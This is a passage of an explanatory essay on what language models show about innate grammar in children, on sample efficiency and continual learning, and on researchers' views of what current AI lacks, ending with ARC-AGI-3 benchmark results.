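Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training a model corresponds to evolution and not to childhood, so it makes little sense to compare its training data with the words a child hears. They distinguish evolution from learning, in which experience changes an individual, and from maturation, in which experience only triggers an ability that was already there. Chomsky's followers describe children's acquisition of language as maturation. Because Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro classify training as evolution, they think it can't show whether children learn grammar or mature into it.

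They also offer a way to test whether training has given a model something like a newborn's innate grammar. If it has, the model should learn an unfamiliar human language from little data but struggle with an impossible language, as people do.

The experiments by Jia's group come close to this test, and the result is unfavourable. After training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, Llama 3.2 learned fully reversed English as easily as the control, and Qwen2.5 learned the counting rule with almost no difficulty. The experiments aren't conclusive, because altered English keeps a vocabulary that the models had already learned. A better test would compare a natural language absent from the training text with an impossible version of it.

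The comparison is also weak because a newborn hasn't learned any words, while a trained model has learned hundreds of thousands in many languages. The model's training must therefore cover both what a child inherits and what the child learns from experience.

In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), a model first goes through preliminary training inspired by Chomsky's theory and only then learns from natural text. The first stage gave the model a preference for natural language over versions that were shuffled, reversed or given rules based on counting. Engineers can thus give an ordinary transformer a more human-like starting point without changing its learning rule. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will learn from as little data as a human does. Bowers and Mitchell say that an earlier attempt to build a universal grammar into a network didn't reduce the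 data required by much.

### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Some of Chomsky's defenders answer Piantadosi and Hinton by denying that language models have really learned grammar. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues dismiss the models as probabilistic systems that analyse strings of words, and say that human language instead builds hierarchical structures in the mind.

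Futrell and Mahowald call this reply the "String Statistics Strawman". A system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn from sound waves but know more than acoustics. They give the example of turning statements into questions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who always moved the first "is" would get simple sentences right but this one wrong.

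In 2018, researchers found that recurrent networks trained on this task learned a rule based on word position. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and these learned the rule based on structure. Linguists had treated a preference for structural rules as a sign of innate grammar, but the models acquired it through a change in training objective.

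This weakens the claim that learning structural rules from examples requires a built-in grammar. It doesn't show how children learn them, since a child might start with knowledge of grammar even if a network can manage without it. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models don't replace linguistic theories, and consider the models compatible with both Chomsky's tradition and its rivals.

Bowers and Mitchell argue for innate biases mainly on the grounds that children learn language quickly. They say children can do this because they expect the kinds of pattern that human languages have, and that models without this expectation need far more text. The BabyLM results make the gap look smaller for grammar, but no model has yet learned to talk like a five-year-old from what a five-year-old hears. If one did, without earlier training on grammar, their argument would be much weaker. If models keep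 failing, it could be because they lack an innate grammar, or because they are generally poor at learning from limited data, which would affect other subjects too.

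## Learning from little experience and learning continuously

Language models need far more text than a child does to learn language, and many AI researchers suspect that they are poor at learning from limited data in general. A person can learn the rules of a new game in minutes and remember them years later. A large language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and its weights normally stop changing once people start using it.

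The strongest current argument for brain-like learning rests on two abilities that people have. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Continual learning means acquiring lasting new skills and knowledge while in use, without losing old ones. A machine that did the full range of human work would probably need both, because no training set covers everything that comes up in a job.

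### Byrnes's argument for a simple core

Steven Byrnes makes the argument most fully in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks the human cortex has a "simple(ish) core" of intelligence that language models lack. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In his view, the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm and starts with random connections.

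He argues from evolution that the algorithm is fairly simple. Besides the earlier point about rocket engineering, he says that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome and that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.

Byrnes considers language models a different kind of system because they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Imitation gives them impressive abilities quickly, but he expects those abilities to level off near what people already know. When people don't understand a remark, they notice and ask about it, and don't usually start repeating it. Children who grow up without any grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but a language model that started from random weights and never saw grammatical text would not.

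Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so it had to reach the level of a skilled player on its own, but it then needed little extra work to go far beyond that. He sees general intelligence as the ability to figure out things one doesn't yet know. For example, a person learning to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain first. His test for AGI is whether a machine could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He believes language models will never pass this test, whatever developers add to them.

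On Byrnes's low estimate of the brain's computation, one gaming graphics card could both train and run such a system. He also expects training to take a couple of weeks. At human speed, one card would need 20 years to get through 20 years of experience, so finishing in two weeks would take about 500 cards in parallel. If leaving out the neurons cuts the computation a hundredfold, as he estimates, about five would be enough. A university could afford either number, so if Byrnes is right, hardware isn't what holds AGI back.

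He expects that once such a system is clearly on the way to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take very little further research. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models. Any obstacle he can imagine would also have stopped the system from becoming useful. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but has little confidence in the numbers.

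### Objections to the simple core

One objection is that if a much better algorithm existed, companies spending billions on AI would probably have found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely turn up long after they first became possible, but gives exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. In mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis remains unsolved despite a $1 million prize, though its proof might turn out to be elegant. These cases show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, but not that this has happened in AI. His better evidence is that neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the six layers of the cortex do, and only toy simulations based on them.

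A simple core might still take a long time to develop. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to today's systems. Byrnes answered in a note added in July 2026 that the long series of improvements resulted from language models' reliance on data and compute, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share. Another reader cited Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, much less is missing than Byrnes supposes.

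The most serious objection is that the right algorithm would achieve little by itself. A human brain needs 5 to 15 years of upbringing before it is much use for science. During those years, adults teach the child, correct mistakes and provide examples to imitate, and no known genius grew up without human contact. Human language may have taken centuries or millennia to develop. Someone could therefore program the cortex's algorithm correctly, test it in a bare simulation, see nothing impressive and reject the theory.

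Byrnes accepted part of this and changed his claim that a simulation based on a correct theory *would* do everything the cortex does to say that it *could*. But he thinks a programmer could easily supply the environment. He suggests a simulated space where the system can move around and stack blocks, along with access to the internet, especially its videos. Energetic, curious people teach themselves mathematics or programming from a library, and the Nicaraguan children built a grammar that no adult had shown them.

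But the Nicaraguan children had each other, and the library contains what earlier people worked out. Byrnes's examples suggest that a good learner can do without lessons, but not that it can do without company or culture. A machine that learned from the internet would have both in some form. It might still have to wait for the results of its actions, like the cook with the soufflé. If so, two weeks of training would be optimistic for many skills.

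### Why new training erases old skills

Language models can't simply keep training on whatever their users tell them, because new training damages what a network already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights is enough to show it. Let the output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and suppose the network has learned to answer 1 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A program now trains it to answer 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is zero, so only w₁ affects the answer. Training raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ alone. The network gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one is now 1.5.

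Weights of 1 and 0 would have handled both examples. The program didn't find them because it no longer saw the old example, so nothing pushed w₂ down. Several remedies exist:

| Training method | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to old example (should be 1) | Answer to new example (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| New example only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Penalty for changing the weights | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
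| Replay of the old example | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Projection | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Here the network ends up halfway and gets both examples slightly wrong. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. Projection allows only changes that keep the old answers the same, so whenever w₁ rises, w₂ has to fall by the same amount. A fourth approach, in a large network, is to give each task its own small set of extra weights.

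Real models show the same damage. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a study in which further training weakened language models' reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of particular fields. Larger models forgot more, at least between 1 and 7 billion weights. Another study found that part of the apparent loss is knowledge the model still has but no longer applies to the task, and that freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevents this.

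Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta trained a network on thousands of picture-sorting tasks, one after another. Its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few little-used units with new ones that have random weights.

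### Fast and slow learning in the brain

Brains have to solve the same problem. The leading explanation of how they do it, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, is that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns quickly. It stores each event with a small, distinctive set of active neurons, so a new memory overlaps little with earlier ones. The cortex learns slowly and picks up what many events have in common. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, which can absorb them a little at a time, mixed with older material.

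This is the brain's version of the replay described in the table. Recordings from rats support the theory, because they show that neurons that fire in sequence as a rat runs through a maze fire in a similar sequence while it sleeps. The case of Henry Molaison, an American who lost much of his hippocampus in an operation in 1953, also supports it. He kept many of his older memories but could hardly form new ones of facts or events.

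Engineers can give a machine replay without building a hippocampus. The DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2015 stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them. Developers of language models can do something similar with old training text. Hou and colleagues cite work in which models with up to 10 billion weights trained on large new collections of text and lost almost nothing they had learned before, because the developers mixed in a small share of the old text and raised the learning rate again at the start of the new training.

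But this method suits large batches of new text. A person can remember a single remark for life, but when a developer trains a network on one example, the update is either too weak to matter or strong enough to do damage.

### What current systems use instead

Hou and colleagues describe three places where a system can keep what it has learned: the text it is currently processing, external storage, and its weights. Adding information to the text is quick and takes little compute, but the information doesn't last. Information in the weights is the easiest to recall, though changing them takes a lot of compute.

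The text in front of a model is its context window, and a model can learn a surprising amount within it. For example, if someone explains the rules of an invented game, the model will play by them. Some windows now hold a million tokens, but the speech a child hears, at about 28,000 tokens a day, would fill one in five weeks. Models also use some parts of a long text less reliably than others. When the window fills up, the system has to summarise or discard something. Hou and colleagues describe a case in which a summary left out the reason for a hard-won improvement, which can lead the system to undo the improvement without anyone noticing.

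External notes last longer. The system writes facts to a file or database, and a search program later returns the relevant ones to the context window. Some designs imitate human memory by letting unused notes fade. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each new skill as a short program in a library, so learning one skill can't overwrite another. Such notes work only if the search finds the right one at the right moment. They also suit knowledge that people can write down, which excludes much of a craftsman's skill.

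Further training changes the weights themselves, and recent work has made it less destructive. Hou and colleagues report a finding by Idan Shenfeld's group that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples written by someone else. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 20% of the time, correctly in a second wording 5% of the time, and otherwise wrongly. If an expert's example uses the second wording, training on it pushes that wording towards 100%. Reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer the model produces, so in the ideal case it ends up at 80% and 20%. A standard measure of how far the model has moved, the KL divergence, is

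ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 for the expert's example, and ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.4 for reinforcement learning.

A model forgets less when training changes it less. But this only works if the model sometimes gets the answer right by itself, which it may never do on a truly unfamiliar task.

Some systems train while they are answering. One method, TTRL, has a model answer a question many times, treats the most common answer as correct and trains the model on it. In tests reported in 2025, this raised a small model's score on a mathematics competition from 13% to 40%. It can also reinforce a mistake if the most common answer is wrong. Another method, TTT-E2E, updates some of a model's weights as the model reads a long text. In tests on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted words as well as an ordinary transformer and ran up to 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at finding one specific detail. According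 to the two-system theory, slow learning in the cortex has a similar weakness.

A few designs connect these stores. SKILL0 builds a library of skills, then trains the most useful ones into the weights, much as the hippocampus is thought to teach the cortex. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on a 2025 interview, argues that continual learning can be a property of a whole system even if the language model inside it never changes. Whether that is enough depends on how much of a job can be written down as facts and procedures. Developers have shown that each of these methods works for particular tasks, but nobody has yet shown a system that gets steadily better at a whole job for years.

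### What other researchers think is missing

Sutton doesn't think notes are enough. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in September 2025 and, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, summarized his view that language models can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however large they get. With that architecture, developers wouldn't need a separate training phase. Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They explain their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026).

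Sutton and Javed mainly argue that the world is far more complex than any mind or simulation, partly because it contains so many other minds. Any learner therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is any good. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful that models can make up for a shortage of text by learning from data they generate themselves, but they count data from acting in the real world as self-generated, which is close to what Sutton wants.

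Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size and have the network learn those sizes, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. He would combine this with continual backpropagation. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these methods, because the model has to learn how to learn along with everything else. The evidence is incomplete because the *Nature* experiments dealt mainly with networks that stop learning, a different problem from forgetting, and used networks much smaller than a language model.

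Oak Lab's founders also want a mind with a trillion weights to run on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with current technology, since just holding that many weights in memory would probably take more power than that. To achieve all they want, the founders therefore need better hardware as well as a better algorithm. Sutton treats animal learning as "a source of inspiration but not constraint".

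Others also emphasize memory. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and gave the lack of continual learning as one reason. He compared a person's waking experience to a context window, and said that language models have nothing like the process that moves that experience into long-term memory during sleep. But he warned against close analogies with animals, because evolution and AI training are so different. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and mentioned continual learning, better memory and learning from a few examples. Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist, and three colleagues called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement" in a 2017 article.

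Yann LeCun thinks the main thing AI lacks is a model of how the world works. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In a 2022 paper he proposed a system that predicts what will happen in abstract terms, without filling in every detail, and uses those predictions to plan. The design borrows its broad outline from psychology, but it learns by backpropagation. In 2025 his group at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video, an amount that would take a person about 170 years of waking life to watch. It then trained on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could direct robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

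Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He sees people as proof that something better is possible, but declined to say what he thinks it is. He also said neurons might do more computation than most researchers assume. If so, the claim that hardware holds AI back would regain some support.

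A month later, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, who now heads Convergent Research, suggested to Patel that the missing part may be the goals the brain trains itself to meet. Language models are trained towards a simple goal, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution gave the brain many goals, which vary by region and stage of childhood and together act as a curriculum.

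Marblestone uses a theory of Byrnes's to explain how this could work. Older parts of the brain have crude built-in reactions, such as flinching when something small and dark rushes towards the body. Another region learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, using all the information in the cortex. Since that information includes a concept of spiders, the region soon predicts a flinch at the word "spider" as well. Someone told that there is a spider on their back then reacts correctly the first time.

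If so, part of people's sample efficiency comes from outside the cortex, and copying the cortex's algorithm wouldn't reproduce all of it. Marblestone points out that the hypothalamus, which controls many innate drives, has more cell types than the cortex. But he thinks a capable machine may need only a few drives, such as curiosity, and a trained language model may need fewer still. He said he had no "super strong claim that LLMs can't do it", and guessed AGI was about ten years away.

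| Researcher | What is missing | Does it have to come from the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The cortex's learning algorithm | He expects so, but only the algorithm, not the cells |
| Sutton | Learning from experience while in use | No, it only has to do the same job |
| Karpathy | Lasting memory, among other things | No |
| Hassabis | Possibly continual learning and better memory | No, though the brain is a useful guide |
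| LeCun | An abstract model of the world to plan with | No |
| Sutskever | Better generalisation | He hasn't said |
| Marblestone | Possibly the brain's many built-in goals | He wants to study the brain to find out, but makes no strong claim |

Even Byrnes doesn't claim that no other design could work. The research organisations closest to his and Marblestone's view have so far produced mostly tools and plans. According to Marblestone's interview, the Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, has started a project on vision systems that need less training because they have built-in assumptions that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. E11 Bio, which Marblestone's organisation supports, is trying to cut the cost of mapping every connection in a mouse's brain from billions of dollars to tens of millions. Such a map could help researchers choose between theories of the cortex, but it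 wouldn't directly reveal the learning algorithm.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Byrnes's expectation that imitation would level off near existing human knowledge has become harder to defend. Genewein and colleagues list work that AI systems did in 2026, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the conversion of 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Developers now train these systems by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. But a computer can check many proofs and test whether code runs, so these subjects offer far more practice with clear feedback than running a company does. Sutton similarly argues that in mathematics and board games a program is given the effects of each permitted move, whereas in most of life a learner has to discover them.

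ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests that kind of discovery. It puts the player into small game-like environments with no instructions. The player has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

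Within six months, systems built around language models went from almost complete failure to a fairly good score on games whose rules nobody had told them. This is strong evidence against the view that such systems can't work out unfamiliar tasks. It also counts against Sutton's remark that the field has no system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though the games are much simpler than the world he has in mind.

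On the same day, ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize compares models using its Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a company use its own features for managing the context window. OpenAI's features decided what the model kept in view, what it summarised and what it dropped. Better context management therefore added 37 points without any change to the model's weights.

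That result supports the view that software around a model can make up for some of what the model lacks. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

Neither score shows that Astra learns as efficiently as a person. A score on the games doesn't account for the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model, some of which may have involved similar games. People also have years of experience before the test, but they have encountered far fewer words. A fair comparison would have to count everything each learner had experienced before the first move.

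The scores are also weak evidence of lasting learning. The model can learn a game within its context window but be no better at a related game a month later, unless the system saves its notes and retrieves them. A test of continual learning would give a system a long series of related tasks, spread over weeks, and compare it with a fresh copy that had seen none of them. It would also check at the end whether the system could still do the earliest tasks.
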